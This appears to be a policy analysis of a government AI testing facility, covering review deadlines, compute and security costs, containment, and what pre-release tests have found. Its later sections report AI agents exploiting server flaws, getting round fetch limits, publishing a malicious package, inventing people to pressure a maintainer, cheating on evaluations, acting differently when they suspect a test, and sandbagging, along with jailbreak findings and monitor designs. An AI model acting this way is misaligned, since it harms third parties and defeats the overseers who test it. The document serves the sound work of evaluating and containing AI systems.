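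In a commentary on the blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, objects that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest. Khan proposes either funding the agency to keep up or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. Testers will also probably take longest over models with unfamiliar abilities or puzzling results, which are the models that most need a finished review.

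An agency that can always extend a 30-day review by another 30 days may start to treat 60 days as the normal period. A law could allow only one extension and require the agency to name the unfinished test. It could also set different defaults for late reviews, depending on how easily the developer can reverse the release. The developer might be allowed to open an online service to a limited group of customers, but have to wait until the extension runs out to publish a model's weights.

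The default matters even more under a licensing law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Under a rule like that, a model stays off the market if the agency doesn't answer in time, unless the law provides otherwise.

### How a queue forms

The number of test teams largely determines how often reviews are late. In this illustrative example, developers submit 20 covered releases a year and each review takes 30 days on average. The average number of reviews running at once is

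a = 20 × 30/365 = 1.64.

Two teams may be too few, even though they could complete about 24 reviews a year, because models don't arrive at even intervals. If three developers submit models in the same week, at least one has to wait, even if both teams were idle the month before.

The standard M/M/c queue, a model from operations research, estimates the wait. It assumes that submissions arrive at random, that review times vary widely around their average, and that c teams take the models in order. The average wait before a review starts is

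W = P × 30/(c − a) days,

where P is the probability that a new submission finds every team busy. The formula for P is longer, but it gives 0.74 for two teams and 0.29 for three.

| | Two teams | Three teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time each team is busy | 82% | 55% |
| Average wait before a review starts | 62 days | 6 days |
| Models that wait more than 30 days | 52% | 7% |

Adding a third team increases testing capacity by half and cuts the average wait by about 90%. Suppose the law sets a deadline of 30 days from submission and allows a model to be released if its review isn't finished by then. If two teams still tested every model in order, about half of the models would go on sale before their tests had started, even though the law requires a test for every model.

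The waits depend on how many models are submitted, when they arrive and how much review times vary. Belfield expected frontier developers to do only one or two large training runs a year. At that pace, five developers would submit at most ten models a year, which two teams could handle with an average wait of about six days. At 25 submissions a year, two teams would keep falling further behind, while three would keep the average wait to about 15 days. If every review took exactly 30 days, the waits would be roughly half as long, so a firm limit on each review would shorten the wait for later models. Real submissions may bunch together more than random ones because companies often time their launches to answer a competitor's, which would lengthen the waits.

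In a facility with three teams, each team would be free 45% of the time. This spare time lets the facility start promptly when several models arrive together, which is a reason to keep all three teams, though a budget office might reasonably ask why one shouldn't be cut. Without spare time, the facility would have to delay launches or let models be released untested. In quiet weeks, the teams can re-test old models with new tools and examine foreign models they have downloaded, since they can put that work aside when a new submission arrives.

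## Getting the model into the facility: computing capacity, access and security

Before testing can start, someone has to decide where the model will run. It could stay on the developer's servers, with testers connecting over the internet or working on the company's premises. It could run in a sealed environment that neither side fully controls. Or the developer could give officials the weights to run on a government machine.

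How much of the model testers can examine is a separate choice. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next token, and sometimes lets testers retrain the model on their own data. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A developer could offer grey-box access over the internet, and a government that held the weights could still limit most of its staff to sending prompts.

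| Where the model runs | Tests this allows | What could leak | Who could interfere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's servers, over the internet | Question sets, agent tasks and attacks on the real filters; retraining if the developer offers it | Test questions, to the developer; answers, to anyone who steals an access key | The developer, which could supply a different version or adjust the filters |
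| Developer's premises | The same tests, plus study of the model's internals and development records | Company secrets that officials see; classified questions, unless the machine is secured | The developer, which runs the machines and keeps the records |
| Sealed environment | Any test that both sides approved beforehand | Little while the seal holds; weights and questions if it fails | Whoever has physical custody of the machine |
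| Government machine | Retraining, study of internals and classified tests; filters and harness only if the developer sends them | The complete weights | Officials, who could set the model up badly or use it for other purposes |

### Remote access and work on site

Remote access is quick and cheap, but testers can't see which model is answering them. A developer could route their requests to a more cautious version than the one it plans to sell. A government could check for this without holding the weights. The developer would first give the government a digital fingerprint of the weights file. Testers would save a random sample of their prompts, along with the probabilities returned for each. Later, an inspector would visit the developer, confirm that the file matched the fingerprint, and run the sample again on that file. The results wouldn't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly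 differently, but a different model should produce noticeably larger differences.

When a model fails a question about a pathogen, testers with only black-box access may also be unable to tell whether it lacks the information or is withholding it. Retraining the model or examining its activations can help distinguish the two.

A competitor can also copy a model by training another one on its answers, a practice called distillation. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through ordinary prompting as medium, and suggest contracts that forbid testers to log answers for distillation. But testers have to keep some logs so that others can check their findings. The ratings are indicative and draw on consultations with 39 experts. The project, which Google supported, considered private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators.

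Officials on the developer's premises can examine the filters and the harness, and ask an engineer why a test keeps crashing. But the arrangement doesn't scale well, because five developers would need five secured rooms, each with its own machines, and the test teams would spend a lot of time travelling between them.

### Sealed environments

A sealed environment relies on chips that encrypt their own memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A test would go roughly like this:

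1. Both sides inspect the test software and agree on its fingerprint.
2. The machine starts up, and the chip signs a statement of exactly what software is running.
3. The developer's computer checks the statement and sends the key that unlocks the weights.
4. The testers check the same statement and send their encrypted questions.
5. The software releases only what both sides agreed to, such as the scores.

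In principle, the government can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. This works for a fixed set of questions but much less well for red-teaming, because red-teamers improvise and the developer would have to approve each new tool.

Someone with physical access to the server may also be able to break the seal. In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, academic researchers with such access used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology. Whoever houses the machine could do the same, so both sides would probably want cameras, tamper-evident cases and a neutral building. A frontier model also has to run on many chips at once, and the data passing between them needs protection. A sealed environment could work for a short set of classified questions, but relying on it for a whole test-bed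 would be risky.

### How much computing the tests need

A hypothetical model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up 2 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need at least 25 chips. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, so this estimate allows for 32 chips in total.

The testers set 1,000 tasks, give the model ten tries at each, and allow 2 million tokens a try:

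1,000 × 10 × 2,000,000 = 20 billion tokens.

If the 32 chips process 10,000 tokens a second, this takes 2 million seconds, or 23 days. Eight copies of the model, on 256 chips, would finish in about 3 days. At $3 per chip per hour, renting those chips for a 30-day month costs

256 × 720 × $3 ≈ $550,000.

The three days of actual testing account for only about $53,000 of that.

Some of these assumptions can be replaced with or checked against published figures. Developers rarely disclose the size of closed models, but Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, half the number assumed here. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that its service had read 608 billion tokens and written 168 billion in one day. The service used about 1,800 chips, which DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour each, and wrote roughly 34,000 tokens a second for every 32 chips.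 DeepSeek's model had 671 billion weights, a third as many as the model in the example. Dividing the speed by three to adjust for size gives about 11,000 tokens a second, close to the assumed 10,000.

The comparison holds only if the larger model also uses a small fraction of its weights for each token, as DeepSeek's does. A model that used all of them would run several times more slowly. Government engineers may also run a newly received model less efficiently than its developers would. If it ran at only a fifth of the assumed speed, eight copies would need about two weeks.

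Ten thousand attempts is probably a high estimate. The UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 that ran a challenge 122 times across seven models. Even if each run had used 100 million tokens, fifty times the allowance in the example, the total would have been about 12 billion.

More chips can't speed up a single attempt, however, because a model writes its tokens one after another. At 60 tokens a second, writing 2 million tokens takes about nine hours and writing 100 million takes 19 days. (Reading tokens is faster.) A very long agent task could use up most of a 30-day review at a facility of any size.

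### Whether a test-bed needs a supercomputer

Testing advanced AI takes far less computing than building it, though the Office of Senator Luján treated the two together when it wrote that only the Energy Department had the computing to do both. Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. By the estimate above, testing one takes a few hundred chips for a few days, and a government can rent them. Khan likewise argues that the tighter limits on CAISI are its supply of expert staff, whom companies can pay more, and its access to classified computing.

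Some tests need more than the estimate allows:

- **Retraining to draw out hidden abilities.** Ordinary retraining keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each weight, including running averages that the training algorithm uses. Two trillion weights would need 32 terabytes, or 400 chips before any working memory. A cheaper method freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. Simon Lermen and others used it in 2023 to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2, in work that Hurel and colleagues cite.
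- **Studying internals.** If each of 100 layers produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording all of them takes 3.2 megabytes per token. A billion tokens would fill 3.2 petabytes. Here the facility would run short of storage before it ran short of chips, and researchers would probably record only a few layers.
- **Simulated networks.** One hundred attempts at once, each against its own imitation company with 20 computers, require 2,000 virtual machines. These run on ordinary servers, but somebody has to build and maintain them.
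- **Several models at once.** Three test teams, each with 256 chips, need 768.

The three teams' 768 chips and another 512 for retraining make 1,280 in total. At $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $2.8 million a month. A cluster of that many chips is less than a quarter of the size of Britain's Isambard-AI, so a test-bed seems to need only part of a supercomputer, or an equivalent commercial cluster.

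Several American public supercomputers are large enough. Perlmutter, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has about 7,000 Nvidia chips, though of an older type. Aurora, at Argonne, has more than 60,000 Intel chips. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, has more than 43,000 from AMD and was built for classified nuclear weapons simulations.

Running a frontier model on government supercomputers such as Aurora would be harder than their chip counts suggest. Developers tailor the software that runs their models to particular chips, and few if any use the kind in Aurora. Moving a model to unfamiliar hardware could take weeks, and a subtle error in the process could make the model look less capable than it is. Supercomputers usually serve many users through a queue and often limit each job to a day or two, but a test-bed would need a section closed to other users, available at short notice and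 for weeks at a time. For a first facility, renting or buying a few hundred chips of the kind developers already use looks simpler.

Another argument for a large public machine comes from OpenAI, which wants the United States to hold "strategic compute capacity" so that it can evaluate, govern and deploy frontier AI when national security demands it. Deploying a model across a government would take far more chips than testing it, so this argument depends on deployment. The national laboratories also have guarded buildings, reliable power and staff with security clearances, which may matter more to a test-bed than fast computers.

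### Containing the model under test

Containment means preventing the model from affecting anything outside the test. It has become a practical problem, because testers now give agents tools and long, difficult goals. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
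- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. A network with no outside connection blocks every route out, including those that a limit written into a tool would miss because its author hadn't thought of them.

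Anthropic regards these cases as much less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built all four evaluations. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* blames a miscommunication between the two companies.

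In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, which Claude found and broke into. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

A government test-bed could easily repeat this mistake. The agency would own the building, a contractor might write the tests, and the developer would supply the model, so each could assume that another had closed the internet connection. An automatic check before every run would help. A small program on the agent's computer would try to reach the internet, and the run would start only if the attempt failed.

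Government ownership didn't prevent an incident at UK AISI. In its July evaluation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Separate test runs can therefore affect one another if they share any outside channel.

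According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which was then its standard practice in cyber tests but no longer is. The agents therefore didn't have to break out of anything. Errors in some of the instructions led agents to believe that the task was impossible within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where the instructions were correct, so the errors can't be the full explanation. The behaviour began on 25 July. Staff noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented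 it.

These incidents are stronger evidence about how people set up tests than about whether sandboxes hold. Anthropic searched recent evaluations run in its own sandbox software and found that models had used misconfigurations, but it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems that were off limits. This is fairly reassuring about today's models, but less so for a test-bed, which would have to examine more capable ones.

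The safest design gives the agent no outside connection and supplies whatever it needs from inside, including local copies of software libraries and imitation websites. An approved list of real websites is weaker, because a list that included GitHub, the code-sharing site, would have allowed much of what happened in July. The facility should also monitor runs live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. UK AISI is also introducing live monitoring, and its staff will now have to justify each use of the internet.

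Isolating a model from the internet makes tests less realistic. Criminals have internet access, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. A simulated internet may also allow the model to detect that it is being tested. A reasonable compromise would be to run most tests offline and a small number online, with a person watching who can cut the connection.

Complete records also matter. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access, so an incident from January 2026 came to light only in August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

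### Classified computing

A test that uses classified data on weapons has to run on a classified network, which is disconnected from ordinary networks and open only to people with security clearances. Someone checks the drive holding the model's weights for malicious software, then carries it in. Any output, including a score, needs a security review before it leaves the network.

Some tests need little computing capacity. If specialists wrote 500 secret questions, put each to the model 20 times, and allowed 10,000 tokens per answer, the total would be 100 million tokens. One copy of the model on 32 chips could process that in under three hours, so a few racks in a secured room would be enough. Classified cyber tests with long agent tasks would need much more capacity.

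Support is a bigger difficulty, because most of the developer's engineers can't look at the error messages if the model behaves strangely on a classified machine. Testers should therefore get the model working on an unclassified copy of the same set-up first. They also need the secret data, but Khan points out that there are no usable arrangements yet for clearing CAISI's staff or for other agencies to contribute material to an evaluation run by the Commerce Department. A government could buy the chips in a few weeks but wait much longer for permission to use them properly.

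### Several companies' weights in one place

Model weights shared outside a company have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A government facility would have much better security, but it would also attract more capable thieves, since one break-in could yield the best models of several companies.

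Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five developers has a 2% chance a year of having its model stolen. Thieves then take an average of 0.1 models a year. If the government keeps copies of all five in one building, which also has a 2% chance a year of a theft that takes every copy, the average doubles to 0.2. More importantly, the chance of losing all five in the same year rises to about 2%, from about three in a billion if thefts from the developers are independent.

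Now suppose that each model stays for only 30 days, one at a time. The facility then adds

5 × 0.02 × 30/365 ≈ 0.008

stolen models a year, less than a tenth of what the permanent store adds. Deleting weights promptly may therefore reduce the risk more than an expensive improvement to the building would. The facility could ask for a model again if it wanted to repeat a test later.

This assumes that thieves get only the models stored there on the day they break in, but an intruder who stays hidden could copy each new model as it arrives. Hurel and colleagues consider access to the computing infrastructure the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke. They recommend credentials that expire automatically, hardware security keys, session logs and environments that don't allow files to leave. A facility could also wipe and rebuild its machines between models, and give each company's model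 its own hardware and encryption key.

The large size of the weights makes them slower to steal over a network. The text of the entire 20-billion-token campaign would take up about 80 gigabytes, one twenty-fifth of the size of the weights. If the facility capped its outgoing connection at 10 megabits a second, it could send out all of that text in about 18 hours, while a thief would need more than 18 days to send out the weights. The cap wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the facility would also need searches at the door and a rule that nobody handles storage devices alone.

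Even a facility that never held any weights would hold information worth stealing, because its reports would describe which attacks work on each company's products. Hurel and colleagues rate the accidental exposure of evaluation results as a high risk. Developers need those details quickly to fix the problems, so the facility can't keep them entirely to itself. It could send each developer the findings on its own products over an encrypted channel and keep the working attacks separate from the summaries that other officials read.

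## What government tests of AI models have found and missed

A secure facility with plenty of chips reduces harm only if four things happen in turn:

1. Testers find a real danger.
2. The developer fixes it.
3. The fix holds when people attack it again.
4. Fewer people come to harm as a result.

The evidence for the first link is strong when the danger is a specific ability, such as hacking. The evidence is weaker for each later link, and no published study seems to have measured the fourth.

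### Finding dangerous abilities

UK AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are imitation company networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a weakly defended range with 32 steps. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

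The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), checked the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

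| OpenAI model | Runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on this range. That is a small sample, but it puts the model's true success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. Besides running known tools, the models formed hypotheses, carried out experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

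AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the models as customers use them. Nobody was defending the network, and a security team would have had many chances to notice an attack that typically lasted 15 hours or more. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and its ranges already begin after the attacker has gained a foothold. The models can evidently take over a fairly well-protected network that nobody is watching, but how often they would succeed against a real company is still unknown.

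OpenAI judges that both Astra models have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support this. A model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy results are mostly evidence about the second ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers the first better, because Irregular tested on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the harder "Elite" category.

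Zero Energy's main weakness as a test is that it is already too easy. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Once a model succeeds every time, the range can measure later models' improvement only by speed and cost. AISI has also had trouble forecasting progress. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The first rate means growth of about 2.8 times a year and the second about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

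A model can also get a high score by cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor it used may miss some cases. Asking the models didn't help much. The Decoder reported that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed. Staff therefore have to read the records of successful runs before reporting a score, which takes time in a 30-day review.

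AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. CAISI has published few findings from its more than 40 evaluations, and the best known concern Chinese models that anyone can download. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models tested for comparison. A joint assessment with AISI in July 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Most of what CAISI has learned about unreleased American models remains private, so outsiders can't tell how often its tests found something the developer had missed.

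### Models that recognise a test

Tests of how a model behaves are harder to trust than tests of what it can do. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave worse in ordinary use.

Test environments can reveal information about the testers. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent in a sandbox worked out which organisation was running it, despite measures to hide this. It also inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

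AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in pre-release testing, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developer intends. This alone doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour in all of those cases, because it might have acted the same way without suspecting a test.

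Anthropic tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested was connected to its choices. Its investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each test record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't adjust the test results to account for awareness.

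A small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Fable 5.2, the publicly available model of the same generation, a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs without that sentence and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a tester who made the test obvious would see only about a fifth of the cheating.

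Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. After Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during AISI's July evaluation, the institute recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

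A simple model shows how awareness can distort comparisons. Let u be the rate of misconduct in ordinary use, t the rate when a model acts on a suspicion that it is being tested, and a the share of test runs in which it does so. The tester then observes a rate of

a × t + (1 − a) × u.

Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of ordinary tasks, but in only 1% when they suspect they are being tested and act on that suspicion. If the older model acts on it in 40% of test runs, the tester sees misconduct in 6.4% of runs. If the newer model does so in 90%, the tester sees misconduct in 1.9%. The newer model looks more than three times safer in testing, although customers would notice no difference.

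AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared after the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

Testers can run the same task with and without the clues and report the difference. They can also build tests from any records of real use the developer supplies. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence of a fault even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. I think this is right because the model may be wrong that nobody is real, as it was in July. Good conduct by a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence.

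### Undeclared poor performance

A model can also perform below its ability on a test without disclosing it, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train the model to fail certain questions, or training could produce the tendency unintentionally. In either case, the model's low score on a test for dangerous abilities would be falsely reassuring.

In 2025 AISI used a game between two teams to test ten methods of detecting when a model deliberately performs below its ability. One team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform under certain conditions, and the other team tried to identify those but couldn't do so reliably. Watching the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Retraining on correct answers was good at bringing out hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so an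 improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

For a safety test, a false alarm of that kind matters less than a missed ability. If a little retraining makes a model good at designing pathogens, someone who stole the model could do the same retraining, whatever caused the first low score. Testers should therefore retrain a model before concluding that it lacks a dangerous skill. This need to retrain is a good reason to give a test-bed more than black-box access.

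Another check is to read the reasoning text that models write while working, but this is becoming less dependable. AISI has tracked the properties that make a model easy to monitor, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report

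In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. The argument rests partly on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

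METR examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that such methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

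The review was fairly light. METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. More access might have settled some of the doubts, though perhaps not most. METR later saw extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to combine the evidence.

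METR's reasoning weakens the case for relying on release tests for loss of control. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough, a low-risk finding becomes less reassuring as they improve. Cotra adds that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or only better at the benchmarks.

### What a release test can and can't measure

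Pre-release tests are best at measuring specific abilities. If a model takes over a network during a test and the testers have ruled out cheating, the test shows that the model has that ability. A failure is weaker evidence, since tight limits on the test may have caused it. Tests of safeguards provide evidence of intermediate strength, because experts can report how many hours they needed to break a filter but cannot predict how long the next team will need.

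Conduct over long use is much harder to measure, even if a model never recognises a test. Suppose that testers run 10,000 agent tasks and see no serious misconduct. The highest rate still consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is about

3/10,000 = 0.03%.

If customers then run ten million tasks a day, the model could seriously misbehave up to 3,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test result. Testers would need ten million clean runs to lower that limit to three. Customers also keep agents running for months, connect them to other agents and give them tasks that no tester thought of. A scheme that covers how models behave therefore needs access to records of their use after release, and needs to require developers to report incidents.

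### Fixing what testers find

Developers can rarely remove a dangerous ability from a finished model without damaging useful ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A model that couldn't hack would therefore probably be a worse programmer too. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI found this effective for open-weight protein models, but warned that the protection might not survive retraining.

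Most fixes therefore concern safeguards. The main public cases from 2025 and 2026 are these:

| Product | What government testers reported | What the developer did | Did the fix hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Several weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole category of forbidden requests | Anthropic repaired the weaknesses and restructured part of its safeguards | A new AISI technique broke this type of filter in February 2026 |
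| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | CAISI found that an attacker could take over a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites | OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day | No public retest |
| Biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | UK AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses | OpenAI changed its software, filters and enforcement in response to some of them | The same AISI technique broke one of GPT-5's filters in February 2026 |
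| Cyber safeguards in GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | UK AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work | OpenAI updated the safeguards | AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem |

The second case is good evidence that a developer will act quickly, but weaker evidence for testing before release. CAISI learned how ChatGPT Agent worked through early access, but found the flaws in the released version. All four accounts come from the companies and institutes involved, which have little reason to publicise a report that the developer ignored, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of reported flaws developers fix.

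Signs of a worrying ability can still lead a developer to strengthen safeguards before launch. While GPT-6 Astra was in development, OpenAI decided it could not rule out the "Critical" level and scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls. It based this decision on its own preliminary evaluations, so the case is stronger evidence for testing in general than for government testing.

When a government tests a model shortly before release, the developer has little time to act on the findings. AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within days. That might be enough time to adjust a filter, but hardly enough to retrain the model and test it again.

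### Whether the fixes hold

By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, but they were getting harder to find. Its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. An amateur might give up long before that, but a state or a well-organised criminal group probably wouldn't.

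Such progress can reverse. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that it described as generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. However, the technique set off many alarms while searching for a jailbreak, so a company that watched for repeated alarms could ban the attacker before the search succeeded. Testing only the filter would miss that protection, while testing the whole service might overstate it if attackers can easily open new accounts.

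OpenAI re-runs old attacks against its new models, and says this ensures that GPT-6 Astra resists the jailbreaks found in earlier testing. This helps catch old flaws that reappear, but the model could still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has tried. According to OpenAI's account of Astra's development, the model refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

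That cuts the share of requests that get through from 41% to 8.5%. A determined attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed against Astra is

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%,

compared with more than 99% for the older model. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. Still, a refusal rate that sounds high for a single request can be poor protection against someone patient.

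A government could strengthen this link cheaply by routinely paying the same red team to return a month after each fix, try the old attack again, and spend a fixed number of hours looking for new ones. Publishing only the number of hours the team needed to find a new attack would let outsiders follow progress without giving attackers instructions.

### Whether fewer people come to harm

Strong early links don't guarantee a large effect at the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers find 80% of the serious flaws in a model, the developer fixes 80% of those, half of the fixes hold, and half of the attackers whom a lasting fix stops give up instead of finding another tool. Testing then prevents

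0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 16%

of the harm that people would otherwise have done through those flaws. The last factor may be the least certain, because attackers can wait a few months for an open-weight model with similar abilities.

Tests can also reduce harm by warning possible victims, even if the model isn't changed. Constantin reported that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. It is unknown whether they did so, or whether it prevented any break-ins.

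Researchers could measure whether government tests reduce misuse by choosing at random which models to test, but this would leave dangerous models untested and take too long. Suppose an untested model leads to ten confirmed cases of serious misuse in its first six months, testing prevents three of them, and the count varies between models with a standard deviation of eight. Researchers would need about 220 models for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which would take eleven years at 20 releases a year.

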